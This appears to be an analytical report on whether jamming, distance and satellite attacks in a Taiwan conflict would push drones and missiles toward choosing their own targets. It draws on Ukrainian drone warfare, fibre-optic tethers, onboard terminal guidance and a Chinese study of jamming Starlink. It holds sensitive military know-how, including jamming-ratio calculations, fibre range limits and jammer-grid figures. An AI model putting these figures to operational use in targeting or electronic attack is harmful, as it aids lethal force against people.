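# Communications denial over ocean distances as a driver of weapon autonomy

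## The argument that distance forces weapons to choose their own targets

Most uncrewed weapons depend on a radio link that carries camera pictures to a person and steering commands back, and that person decides what the weapon hits. Communications denial is the loss of that link, whether an enemy cuts it, geography blocks it or the operator's own side deliberately stops transmitting. In Ukraine both armies jam each other's drones. Manufacturers have responded with fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and with software that steers the last part of the flight, but a person still picks the target in both cases.

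A war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, would take place mostly across water, at longer ranges than the war in Ukraine and against ships. Those ranges, together with jamming, radio silence and attacks on satellites, might push uncrewed weapons past the point they have reached in Ukraine, to choosing their own targets. Whether this happens matters for arms control as well as for human control of weapons, because a government that believes its weapons will fail unless they choose targets alone has little reason to sign a treaty that forbids it.

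The case for "yes" runs in four steps:

1. The link between the weapon and its operator will fail for some or all of the flight.
2. Nothing can replace it. No cable reaches that far, and relay aircraft and satellites will not survive or will not get a signal through.
3. The target moves, so coordinates stored at launch are out of date on arrival. A ship at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour.
4. Therefore the weapon must select its target itself.

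Each of the cases below, from Ukraine's front line to the treaty talks in Geneva, tests one or more of these steps. The last step is the most questionable because it does not follow from the other three as directly as it seems to.

### How a weapon loses its operator

Four things can break the link between a weapon and its operator. An enemy can jam it by transmitting radio noise or false signals so that the receiver cannot recover the wanted signal, as when a warship drowns out the command frequency of an approaching drone. Distance can break the link without any enemy action, because the signal from a transmitter on the beach passes above a drone boat that has sailed over the horizon. Satellites can fail or come under attack, and an operator who steers by satellite may then lose every boat at once. A force may also choose not to transmit, since transmissions give away a ship's position.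 A captain under emission control (a deliberate limit on radio and radar transmissions) may launch a missile and then send it no further signals.

Planners can prepare for distance years ahead. Jamming comes and goes, and it is strongest near the jammer. Radio silence is the commander's choice, and the commander can break it when the target is worth the risk. In a Taiwan war, several of these causes of lost communications would probably occur together. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) plan for defending the island with drones, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect a Chinese invasion to begin with attacks that blind satellites, cut digital networks and jam navigation signals before anyone fires a shot.

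### Horizon and noise

Radio at the frequencies that carry video travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits its reach. The radio horizon in kilometres is about

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Put one antenna at 25 m, on a ship's mast, and the other at 10 m, on a low-flying drone. The result is 4.12 × (5 + 3.16), or about 34 km. More transmitter power barely helps. Height does, though slowly, because of the square roots: an aircraft at 10,000 m can reach the same drone from about 425 km away.

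Jamming is a contest of signal strength at the receiver. In free space, with nothing in the way, radio power falls with the square of the distance, which gives

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

J/S is the jamming-to-signal ratio at the weapon. P_J and P_S are the effective powers of the jammer and the operator, meaning transmitter power multiplied by the focusing effect of the antenna, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the weapon. If the powers are equal, the operator is 500 km away and the jammer is 50 km away, the ratio is 10², so the noise arrives a hundred times stronger than the command. At 5 km from the jammer, it is ten thousand times stronger. Bailey and Kagan (2024), in *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics*, note that ships make excellent platforms for electronic warfare. A weapon attacking such a ship gets steadily worse reception as it approaches, with the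 worst in the last minutes, when an operator would want to check the target.

Engineers can offset some of the jammer's advantage. A directional antenna on the weapon, aimed up at a relay aircraft or satellite, collects far more signal from that direction than from a jammer on the sea below. If the difference is a factor of 100, it cancels the jammer's advantage in the first example. Spread-spectrum radio spreads a message over a wide band of frequencies according to a code. The receiver uses the same code to recombine the message, while the jammer's noise stays spread out. The gain is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. A link of 50 kilobits per second, spread over 50 megahertz, gains a factor of about 1,000, enough to turn 100 to 1 against the operator into 10 to 1 in favour. Video at 5 megabits per second in the same band gains only a factor of 10, which leaves the ratio at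 10 to 1 against the operator.

So video fails long before short messages do. The link can therefore work to varying degrees, but the first step of the argument treats it as either present or absent. Messages from the weapon to the operator are more likely to get through than commands to the weapon, because a jammer 50 km from the weapon is still at least 450 km from the operator's receiver.

### Tens of kilometres or thousands

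Most of Ukraine's drone fighting takes place within tens of kilometres of the front. Bailey and Kagan give ranges of about 10 km for hand-held quadcopters and 40 to 50 km for larger ones on one-way attacks. Both sides also have fixed-wing drones that can fly 2,000 km or more, but they mostly send these to fixed targets, for which stored coordinates are good enough. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 to 180 km wide. Guam, which has the westernmost large American bases on American soil, is more than 2,500 km from Taiwan. *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, from the Australian Army Research Centre, cautions that armies need to adjust lessons from Ukraine for geography before using them elsewhere.

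Distance alone would not break a direct radio link in the Taiwan Strait, though jamming or strikes on the transmitters might. Pettyjohn and Campbell would have Taiwan begin its drone attacks about 80 km offshore. By the horizon formula, an antenna on a hill 265 m high could reach a drone flying 10 m above the water at that range, and Taiwan has mountains more than ten times as high. From Guam, the distance rules out a direct link even without enemy interference. The operator would need either satellites or a chain of at least three relay aircraft at 10,000 m, all in place at once.

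Some of the distance is also avoidable. Bailey and Kagan propose placing tens or hundreds of thousands of long-range quadcopters on the Taiwanese, Japanese and possibly Philippine islands. They reckon this could give nearly continuous coverage from Penghu, a Taiwanese island group in the Taiwan Strait, to Kyushu in southern Japan, with one significant gap. Hanacek and Richards point out in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that the width of the Strait is a problem for the attacker too. A drone carrying ten pounds across it would generally weigh several hundred pounds and burn fuel, whereas defenders on Taiwan could use a light battery-powered drone to deliver the same load against nearby ships.

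### What the weapon does alone

What a lost link costs depends on how much the weapon can do without it. Onboard autonomy comes in four levels:

- Navigation is finding the way. A drone boat follows a planned route to a patch of sea after jamming has cut off its GPS.
- Terminal guidance is steering the last part of the flight toward a target that a person has already picked. An operator marks a landing craft on the screen, and the drone keeps heading for it after the video drops out. Ukrainian companies sell cheap versions of this under the name "pixel lock".
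- Target reacquisition is finding a chosen target again after it has moved. A crew fires a missile at one particular destroyer, and twenty minutes later the missile's seeker (its sensor and processor) searches the water around the expected position for that same destroyer.
- Onboard target selection is deciding which object, among several, to attack. The Israeli Harpy drone flies to an area that its crew programmed before launch and hunts there for radars. No person has picked the particular radar.

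If a weapon's communications link fails, nothing replaces it and the target moves, the weapon has to navigate, reacquire the target and steer itself to impact alone. It can do all three while pursuing a ship that a person chose. It has to choose its own target only if the seeker cannot tell the chosen ship from its neighbours, or if nobody had a particular ship in mind at launch. These conditions can both be true at sea, but they concern sensors and intelligence rather than radio, and need separate evidence.

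### The American definitions

American policy makes nearly the same distinction. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more help from an operator. A weapon that a supervisor can override still meets this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though it may track those targets, time its shot and home in on them without help. A fire-and-forget missile also counts as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on.

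The classification depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a type of vessel. If an officer designates a flotilla and fires a missile that selects one ship within it, the missile is semi-autonomous under this wording, even though no person chose the ship. If the officer fires the same missile into a stretch of sea with software set to attack any destroyer, it is an autonomous weapon. Because fleets sail in groups, the definition leaves considerable room for using semi-autonomous weapons against them. Some of what the four-step argument presents as a leap to machine selection already fits a category that American forces use routinely.

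US policy does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, though the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that many believe it does. The primer adds that international forums have no agreed definition of such weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also considers the lack of agreement on the term a critical gap. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's new title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive, with yearly reviews to follow. This report uses the definitions in the 2023 text.

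### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

The link between communications denial and weapon autonomy is conventional wisdom in Washington. The Congressional Research Service says the expected use of autonomous weapons is in places where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems may not work.

T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, made the strong version of this argument in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* in 2023. In Ukraine, each side kept finding ways to jam the other's drones and to get around the jamming. Hammes saw full autonomy as the logical end of that contest, since an autonomous drone has no radio link to attack and needs no GPS. He also argued that such weapons are old. By 1979 the US Navy had fielded the Captor mine, a moored torpedo that launches itself when its sensors confirm a designated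 target, and more than ten countries operate the Harpy. These examples show that weapons can select their own targets, but the Pentagon's directive exempts mines, and a submarine's signature or a radar's emissions are easier to recognize than the right ship in a crowded sea.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make a similar case in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They call the link to the operator the critical weakness of all today's uncrewed systems. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut it, and most drones then crash or drift off course. They propose a weapon that is given a goal and works out the route, the target and the method of attack itself. They write that nobody has fielded such a weapon, although they later describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Hammes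 had counted decades of autonomous weapons in American service. Much of the disagreement is about what "autonomous" means. A Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition because it selects its target, but the CSIS paper requires a weapon to plan its mission from a goal, which a Harpy does not do.

Both texts also rely on a second reason for autonomy, a shortage of operators, which would exist even with perfect communications. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each small attack drone, and Hammes doubts that anyone could use thousands at once with human pilots. If weapons do start selecting their own targets, it will be hard to say how much of the cause was communications denial and how much was the shortage of operators.

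*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, states most flatly that fully autonomous weapons are needed for the island's defence, because communications there may be impossible. The paper also puts these weapons at least five years from operational maturity. It considers a blockade China's most likely strategy, but judges that Washington would be unlikely to use the weapons against one because of the risk of escalation. The claimed need therefore applies mostly to an invasion.

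Pettyjohn and Campbell are planning for an invasion, and their plan comes closest to the four steps. They argue that jamming and distance mean weapons for the outermost zone must navigate and guide themselves to impact. Singling out valuable ships, such as amphibious transports, would take live tracks and long-range communications, which Taiwan should not count on having. Attack drones, missiles and uncrewed boats would therefore leave with a rough estimate of the fleet's position, speed and heading, and attack any ship their own sensors found. Some underwater drones would let the first ships pass and detonate under a later one, in the hope of hitting something more valuable. This approach would waste many weapons. By the plan's own estimate, 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles, flying without GPS or late updates, would damage about ten ships.

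These weapons select their own targets, but crudely, since they need to recognise little more than a ship. People make the important decision when they declare everything in that water a target. That may be defensible during a landing, when few neutral ships would stay in the Strait, though the Chinese fleet would probably include requisitioned civilian vessels and maritime militia (fishing boats and similar craft that the state organises to support its navy). It would be reckless in an open shipping lane. Because the planners are aiming at one known fleet, an American lawyer might still be able to call some of these weapons semi-autonomous.

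Two years earlier, in CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis had expected less autonomy. They thought most American drones would likely remain remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, and they wanted the Pentagon to train many more pilots. The exception was cheap attack drones used against ships, for which they thought fairly simple autonomy would be enough. Distance mattered in their study mainly because it made drones more expensive. A writer in The Diplomat (2025) goes further on cost, with an objection that applies equally to autonomous and connected drones: jam-resistant satellite links and autonomous guidance both raise a drone's price well above the "cheap and plentiful" level that makes mass replacement possible.

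None of these writers denies that jamming will be severe, but the doubters question whether it will be total. Hanacek and Richards think that creative design and tactics can reduce its effects. Paul Scharre, author of the book *Army of None*, gave a more specific reason for doubt in C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*. He described CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to write software for groups of drones in places where interference rules out remote control. Under the specifications, developers could still count on up to 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. That is too slow for flying a drone by video, but Scharre said it could in principle carry snapshots of military objects. A compressed 50-kilobyte image would take eight seconds to send at that rate, and a person's yes or no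 would take almost no capacity, if the reply could get past the jammer near the target.

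## Ukraine's front line: jamming, fibre tethers and onboard terminal guidance

Most of the evidence on how armies respond when an enemy keeps cutting the link between operators and their weapons comes from Ukraine. The main weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that an operator in video goggles flies into the target, usually carrying up to 1.5 kg of explosive. Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million of them a year by 2025, according to Molloy's interview study for the Australian Army Research Centre, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*.

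*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how drones and jammers developed from 2022 to 2025. In 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial camera drones to find Russian columns 8 to 10 km away, and Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers. FPV drones arrived in early 2023, and over that year jammers shrank from multi-ton vehicles to personal devices of 1 to 30 kg. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable followed in 2024, and machine vision became important in 2025.

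### How dense the jamming is

A crew jams an FPV drone by finding its command frequency and transmitting a stronger signal on it. The drone then crashes or, if it has the software, flies home (Ukrainska Pravda, *A shield against FPV drones*, 2025). In 2023 most drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy reports, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range. Jamming at the front is therefore heavy but has gaps.

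*Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2024), a Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) study based on interviews from spring 2023, gives the best count of jammers. In Donbas in 2022, Russia massed up to ten large electronic-warfare systems per 20 km of front. By the time of the interviews, it had thinned them to about one per 10 km, usually some 7 km behind the line, and had given each platoon at least one counter-drone system.

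Later figures describe range or plans more than density. A Ukrainian jamming officer told Ukrinform, in *Electronic warfare battle can be won with medium-range systems*, that Russian equipment strikes up to 45 km away and can disrupt communications over 60 to 80 km. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that the Kyiv firm Kvertus wanted to build a 1,500 km "drone wall" of several thousand detectors and jammers. Three thousand devices would average two per kilometre, but they are much smaller than the systems RUSI counted.

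Estimates of the share of drones lost to jamming range from a third to nearly all. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, published statistics from six months on a Ukrainian drone team in Donbas. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties, unannounced jamming by the team's own side in about 3%, and interference from other drones in at least another 3%. The drones hit their targets in 43% of sorties, so jamming accounts for about 60% of the failures. The success rate falls to 20 to 30% if it includes missions the team turned down because it knew they would fail.

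The forces that do the jamming report much higher figures. Ukraine's Ground Forces credit jamming with stopping more than half of all Russian aerial targets, according to Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) reports a share of up to 95% for a single formation. Neither source explains how the figure was calculated, and a drone that crashes for some other reason is easy to count as jammed.

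Jajcay reports that flying was close to impossible when enemy jammers were on, but that they were not always on, because they also grounded the enemy's own drones. Even on this front, then, the link failed only for hours at a time and in particular places. A fleet that jams drones will face some of the same trade-off with its own radios.

### A cable in place of the radio

Both sides were already considering onboard software as a solution to jamming when Russian engineers tried a simpler one, a fibre-optic cable that kept a human pilot in control. They did so because, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on the drone.

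A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built a fibre drone in 2022 but found the cable unaffordable, at $1,000 for 500 metres. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented the first Russian fibre drones in March 2024. Sutea (2026) recounts in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that these drones appeared at scale in August 2024 in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply road. By early 2026 Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own.

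The fibre is wound on a spool in a cylinder under the drone, which Schwennesen compares to a fishing reel in *Eyewitness to war*. One end of the fibre stays with the operator. The rest unwinds as the drone flies and settles on the ground behind it, so the drone does not have to drag kilometres of cable. Pulses of light carry steering commands to the drone and video back. Radio jamming cannot disrupt this link, and the drone gives off no radio signal for detectors to pick up. The link also works when the drone is below the horizon. The operator can fly it down a stairwell, or land it beside a road and wait for hours, and still have a clear picture.

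The costs are mostly mechanical:

- Weight and speed. The spool needs a bigger frame, stronger motors and a larger battery. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported 10-inch propellers in place of 7-inch ones. The drone ends up slower, less agile and easier to shoot down.
- Snagging. In the woods of Kursk, operators had to fly slowly to keep the fibre off the trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Jajcay notes that the drone cannot easily circle or double back without tangling its own line.
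- Preparation. Crews told CEPA that setting up takes too long. A commander in the Kyiv Independent's report still flew mostly radio drones and used fibre only when he had to.
- Exposure. Fibre shines in sunlight and leads back to the launch site. One Ukrainian unit followed the cables to a Russian drone base and struck it.
- Price. In mid-2025 a drone with 10 km of fibre cost about twice as much as a comparable radio model.

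### How far the cable reaches

In spring 2025 most Ukrainian spools held 10 km of fibre, a few held 15 km, and 20 km spools were still being tested. Later that year Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian fiber-optic drones reach strike range of over 40 kilometers* that developers had doubled the range in three months. He was describing what the drones could do, so his announcement is weak evidence of what most crews were flying.

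Combat use at such distances came in November 2025. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Fields Jam-Resistant 50km Fiber-Optic Drones*, Fedorov confirmed that Russia was using 50 km drones around Pokrovsk, but he described isolated cases and put most models at 10 to 25 km. Molloy puts the typical range in January 2026 at 15 to 25 km on both sides. Sutea names one elite Ukrainian unit with a model that reaches about 40 km, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) quotes an expert who said that 50 km cables had turned up "in some cases". Kostiuk and colleagues cite selected reports of 65 km. A range of 25 km is therefore routine, 40 to 50 km is confirmed but uncommon, and the evidence for 65 km is weak.

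### Marking a target and letting go

Onboard terminal guidance is the other answer to jamming, and it accepts that the link will fail near the target. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a well-documented version, the TFL-1, a small computer that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. An attack with a system of this kind runs roughly as follows:

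1. The operator flies the drone by radio and searches the video for a target. On some drones, recognition software outlines the vehicles it finds.
2. The operator marks one of them, and the software stores what that patch of the image looks like.
3. In each new frame the software searches for the same patch close to its last position and measures how far it has drifted from the centre of the picture.
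4. The flight computer turns the drone until the patch is back in the centre. Repeated many times a second, this steers the drone into the target even if the target is moving and the radio is dead.

Trackers of this type can fail when smoke hides the target or when a similar vehicle passes so close that the software starts following that one instead. The drone may then hit something its operator did not choose, even though it was not designed to select targets.

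A lock-on distance of 500 metres is enough against some jammers but far too short against others. If a drone loses its link once the noise is as strong as the command (J/S = 1), an operator 10 km from a vehicle carrying a jammer needs (9.5 / 0.5)² = 361 times the jammer's effective power to keep the link until the final 500 metres. If the software can lock on at 1 km, 81 times is enough, which a good directional antenna could achieve against a weak portable jammer. A large system that blankets the area breaks the link kilometres earlier, before the operator has seen anything to mark. Locking on from farther away lets a drone tolerate a stronger jammer. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions.

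### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most quoted figures come from the same CSIS study. Drones flown by hand hit their targets 10 to 20% of the time, and drones with autonomous navigation 70 to 80%, which reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results, and a strike counts as a hit if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

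Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check of the CSIS figures. Excluding the 37% of sorties that his team lost to jamming and interference, 43 of the remaining 63 were hits, or 68%. If guidance only cancelled the effect of a broken link, the hit rate would be about 70%, so the upper CSIS figure is plausible. The lower figure looks more like Jajcay's rate with the refused missions included, which makes the improvement seem larger than it would be for a crew that chooses when to fly.

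Field results for the TFL-1 are less impressive. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that it hit in all ten trial launches, then in about half of its first 20 combat uses with Ukraine's Nemesis brigade. Ten hits out of 20 is consistent with a true hit rate of about 27% to 73%, so the sample is too small to show whether the module beats Jajcay's 43%. Smith's (2026) *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* reports that the makers of a newer drone carrying the module claim it is two to four times as effective. Testing the module switched on and off, with the same crews and the same jamming, would give better evidence than all of these figures.

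Ukraine has bought the technology anyway. In 2024 it ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. According to DroneXL (2026), by October 2025 terminal guidance was standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet and modules cost around $70. The newsletter Trench Art says the technology spread to fixed-wing, medium-range drones in 2026, and argues that it has largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

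DroneXL also reports that Ukraine deliberately keeps people in charge of choosing targets for its long-range strikes, because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. This is evidence against the idea that distance leads to machine selection, since on land a longer flight has been a reason for more human control. However, most of those targets are refineries and depots, which don't move, so Ukraine loses few hits under this policy. A similar policy would lose many more hits against ships, because they move.

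### The V2U

One weapon in this war, Russia's V2U strike drone, seems to have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that Russia was using it near the northern city of Sumy, and that it searches for and selects targets itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) summarises the agency's findings. The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an American Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. It has only one GPS module, which the agency took as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

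If that account is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, and jamming contributed to its development. It is also the best single piece of evidence so far for the four-step argument. But the account comes from a party to the war, and a processor's ability to pick out targets doesn't show how often it picks the right ones. In a June 2026 paper, CSIS sets a stricter test than the Pentagon's and names the V2U as the closest anyone has come to passing it. ISW (2025) describes both armies as adding machine learning to their new drones for limited tasks such as terminal guidance and target lock.

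Two years of the heaviest jamming any drone force has faced led to large numbers of drones with fibre-optic cables or onboard trackers, and with both, a person still chooses the target. Fedorov expects fibre drones to push the war toward autonomous drones next. So far, the Ukrainian evidence supports the first step of the argument but only weakly supports the fourth. It bears on the second step mainly through the cable, whose relevance depends on how well it would work over water.

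### Taking the fibre to sea

Ordinary telecom fibre is a glass thread 0.125 mm thick with a plastic coating that brings it to 0.25 mm. From the densities of glass and plastic, a kilometre weighs about 70 grams. The glass loses about 0.2 decibels (dB) of light per kilometre, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. One of Molloy's interviewees, a soldier, put the speed of a fibre drone at 60 km/h. These figures give the following for 50 km, for the 80 km at which Pettyjohn and Campbell would have Taiwan open its drone attacks, and for the narrow and wide parts of the Strait:

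| Distance | Bare fibre | Light that arrives | Flight time | Movement of a 20-knot ship in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 3.5 kg | 1/10 (10 dB) | 50 min | 31 km |
| 80 km | 5.6 kg | 1/40 (16 dB) | 1 h 20 min | 49 km |
| 130 km | 9.1 kg | 1/400 (26 dB) | 2 h 10 min | 80 km |
| 180 km | 12.6 kg | 1/4,000 (36 dB) | 3 h | 111 km |

Signal loss in the fibre is the smallest of the problems. A 3-milliwatt laser would deliver just under a microwatt after 180 km of fibre, about what a sensitive telecom receiver needs, though the tight bends on a spool reduce that somewhat.

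Weight is a more serious problem. The masses leave out the drum, the casing and any slack for manoeuvres. If those add 50%, 180 km of fibre would weigh 19 kg. Ukraine's Vampire, a heavy night bomber drone, carries up to 15 kg for up to 40 km. Even the 3.5 kg of bare fibre needed for 50 km weighs more than twice as much as an FPV drone's explosive charge. Flight time is as serious a problem, because a small quadcopter's battery lasts only tens of minutes. But a fixed-wing aircraft at 150 km/h would cover 180 km in 72 minutes, and both sides in Ukraine are already adapting fixed-wing drones to fibre. A fibre drone that could cross the whole Strait with a warhead big enough to damage a ship is therefore conceivable, but it would be much larger than any fibre drone now flying.

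An invasion fleet would also shorten the drone's flight by sailing toward the defenders. If a drone flying at 60 km/h leaves the beach when a ship is 80 km out and approaching at 20 knots, they meet after about 50 minutes, a little under 50 km from shore. The longest-range fibre drones in Ukraine have flown that far. A slower transport, at 12 knots, would meet the drone a little under 60 km out, which is about the longest range anyone has reported.

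At sea, the fibre can't catch on trees or power lines, but it is exposed to waves and to wind, which Fedorov lists among the weaknesses of long-range models. Currents also drag on the sinking line throughout the flight, and propellers can cut it. It is hard to estimate from experience over Ukrainian fields how often a 50 km fibre would survive these hazards.

### Launching from closer in

The obvious way around the limit is to have another vehicle carry the drone most of the way. Russia's Molniya, a fixed-wing drone, flies to a release point and drops a smaller FPV drone that continues alone. At sea, an uncrewed boat could stop 40 km from the fleet and release a tethered drone.

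The boat then needs a link of its own, but at a location where it is much harder to jam. By the horizon formula, a jammer 25 m up a ship's mast can reach a boat antenna 3 m above the water from about 28 km. At 40 km the boat is below the horizon, and the ship's jammer cannot reach it directly. An antenna on a 1,000 m Taiwanese mountain can reach the same boat from 137 km. A Chinese jamming aircraft above the fleet would also have a line of sight to the boat. But if its power matched the operator's and the operator were 130 km from the boat, the noise at the boat would be only about 11 times as strong as the command, which a spread-spectrum link can overcome. For a radio drone 1 km from the same jammer, the ratio would be about 29,000 to 1.

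The tether is thus more useful for moving the radio receiver away from the jammer than for replacing radio over the whole distance. Fibre covers the last stretch, where jamming is worst. But a patrol aircraft may find the carrier boats, and beyond radio range of a mountain the boats depend on relay aircraft or satellites, as Ukraine's naval drones do. Chinese researchers have already modelled how to jam satellite links over Taiwan.

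Terminal guidance should also work at longer range at sea than on land, because ships are larger than vehicles. A truck is about 7 m long and a large landing ship about 150 m, so if software can lock on to the truck at 1 km, the ship would span as many pixels at about 20 km. Haze will often shorten that range, and a ship may appear large enough to follow but not clear enough to identify. Still, an operator could mark a particular ship many kilometres before the drone reaches the worst jamming, and the drone could then follow it without a link.

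### Torpedoes and guided missiles on a line

Navies have used tethered torpedoes for decades. A heavy torpedo such as the American Mark 48 unreels a thin wire behind it while the submarine unreels its own end, so the wire stays almost still in the water as both move. The German DM2A4 uses glass fibre instead and has a range of more than 50 km. The line lets the crew steer the torpedo using the submarine's sonar, which is larger and better than the torpedo's. If the line breaks, the torpedo keeps searching with its own sonar and can attack what it finds. Submarine crews, who have no usable radio link to the torpedo, have therefore long used a tether as the first choice and the torpedo's own search as the fallback.

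Fibre-guided missiles have a more mixed record. Japan fields the land-based Type 96, which its army bought to hit landing craft as well as tanks. It has a range of around 10 km, and its operator sees through a camera in the nose, as with a fibre drone. Germany, France and Italy worked on a larger missile, Polyphem, with a planned range of about 60 km. The German navy wanted it for its new corvettes, but Germany gave it up in 2003. The ships went to sea instead with the RBS15, which flies more than 200 km and uses its own radar to find its target, with no operator in the loop after launch.

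These weapons and the longest drone cables reach at most 50 to 60 km. In the Strait, a tethered weapon launched from the beaches, Penghu or a boat that has got close can keep a person in control until impact, despite any jamming. That range covers much of the final approach of a landing, so the claim that nothing can replace the radio link is wrong there. It covers little of the fleet's earlier route or its ports of departure.

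Fibre tethers cannot span the open Pacific, and better spools will not change that. A fibre from Guam to Taiwan would weigh at least 175 kg and lose 500 dB, leaving one part in 10⁵⁰ of the light. A milliwatt laser emits about 10¹⁶ photons a second, so the average wait for one to reach the drone would be far longer than the age of the universe. Undersea telecom cables cross such distances with powered amplifiers every 50 to 100 km, but a thin fibre cannot carry the current to run them. A ship, submarine or aircraft would therefore have to bring any tethered weapon within about 50 km of its target, and that carrier would need some other means of finding the target fleet and communicating.

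## The Chinese study of jamming Starlink over Taiwan

A weapon beyond the reach of a cable or a mountaintop antenna can stay in contact with its operator only through relay aircraft or satellites. Ukraine's main satellite network has been Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs with about 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Russia reportedly jammed it with some success in 2022, until SpaceX changed the software. If China could shut Starlink off over a large area, the claim that nothing can replace a lost direct link would be much more plausible.

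In November 2025 the Chinese journal *Systems Engineering and Electronics* published the most detailed public estimate of what it would take to jam Starlink over Taiwan. *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions* (Gu, Yang et al., 2025) modelled a grid of airborne jammers working against Starlink terminals on the ground. The researchers came from Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, a major centre of Chinese defence research.

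### The simulation

*Silencing Starlink over Taiwan would be a massive military challenge*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Pearls and Irritations, describes the method in the most detail. The team wanted to know how many jammers it would take to keep terminals from receiving a usable signal, and how powerful and how far apart the jammers would have to be. They used real data on Starlink's satellites to follow their positions above eastern China for 12 hours. They then added a grid of simulated jammers, 5 to 9 km apart, at a height of 20 km, about twice as high as airliners fly.

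For each point on the ground, the model calculated the strength of the satellite signal a terminal would receive and the combined noise from all the jammers. The team tried several power levels and two kinds of jamming antenna. The wide-beam antenna covered more ground, but its signal was weaker than that of the narrow-beam antenna, which had to be aimed precisely.

The best result came from narrow-beam 400-watt jammers placed 7 km apart. Each suppressed Starlink over an average of 38.5 square km. Taiwan covers about 36,000 square km, so blanketing it would take at least 935 synchronised jammers. With cheaper 200-watt jammers 5 km apart, the number rises to about 2,000.

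The team studied airborne jammers because it judged ground jammers ineffective. A traditional communications satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a jammer can concentrate on that single link. A Starlink terminal switches to another satellite within seconds if noise blocks the first, as the Taipei Times (2025) reports, and it can also change frequency. Its antenna points at the sky and picks up little from the side, where a ground jammer has to be, often with hills or buildings in the way.

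A jammer 20 km overhead has neither problem. It is about 25 times closer than a satellite 500 km up, so its signal is about 25², or 625, times stronger for the same effective power. Because the grid spreads jammers across the sky, another one is likely to be close to a terminal's new line of sight when it switches satellites.

The press accounts list several things that the authors acknowledge leaving out:

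- Measured data on Starlink's terminals. SpaceX does not publish how well the antenna rejects signals from each direction or how much noise the receiver tolerates. The team calls its results preliminary for this reason.
- Spare jammers to replace those that fail or that Taiwan shoots down.
- Terrain, though Taiwan's mountains would block some of the noise.
- Future improvements to Starlink's resistance to jamming.

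Kratos, an American company that sells satellite ground equipment, adds in *Distributed jamming and the implications for commercial space* that the study did not consider how China would protect the jammers from air defences, how long they would have to stay up or what it would take to supply them. Protecting the jammers may matter most. The Maritime Executive's *Study* (2025) points out that the plan requires air superiority, and China would want to jam Starlink at the start of a war, before it controlled the air.

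### Where the 935 comes from

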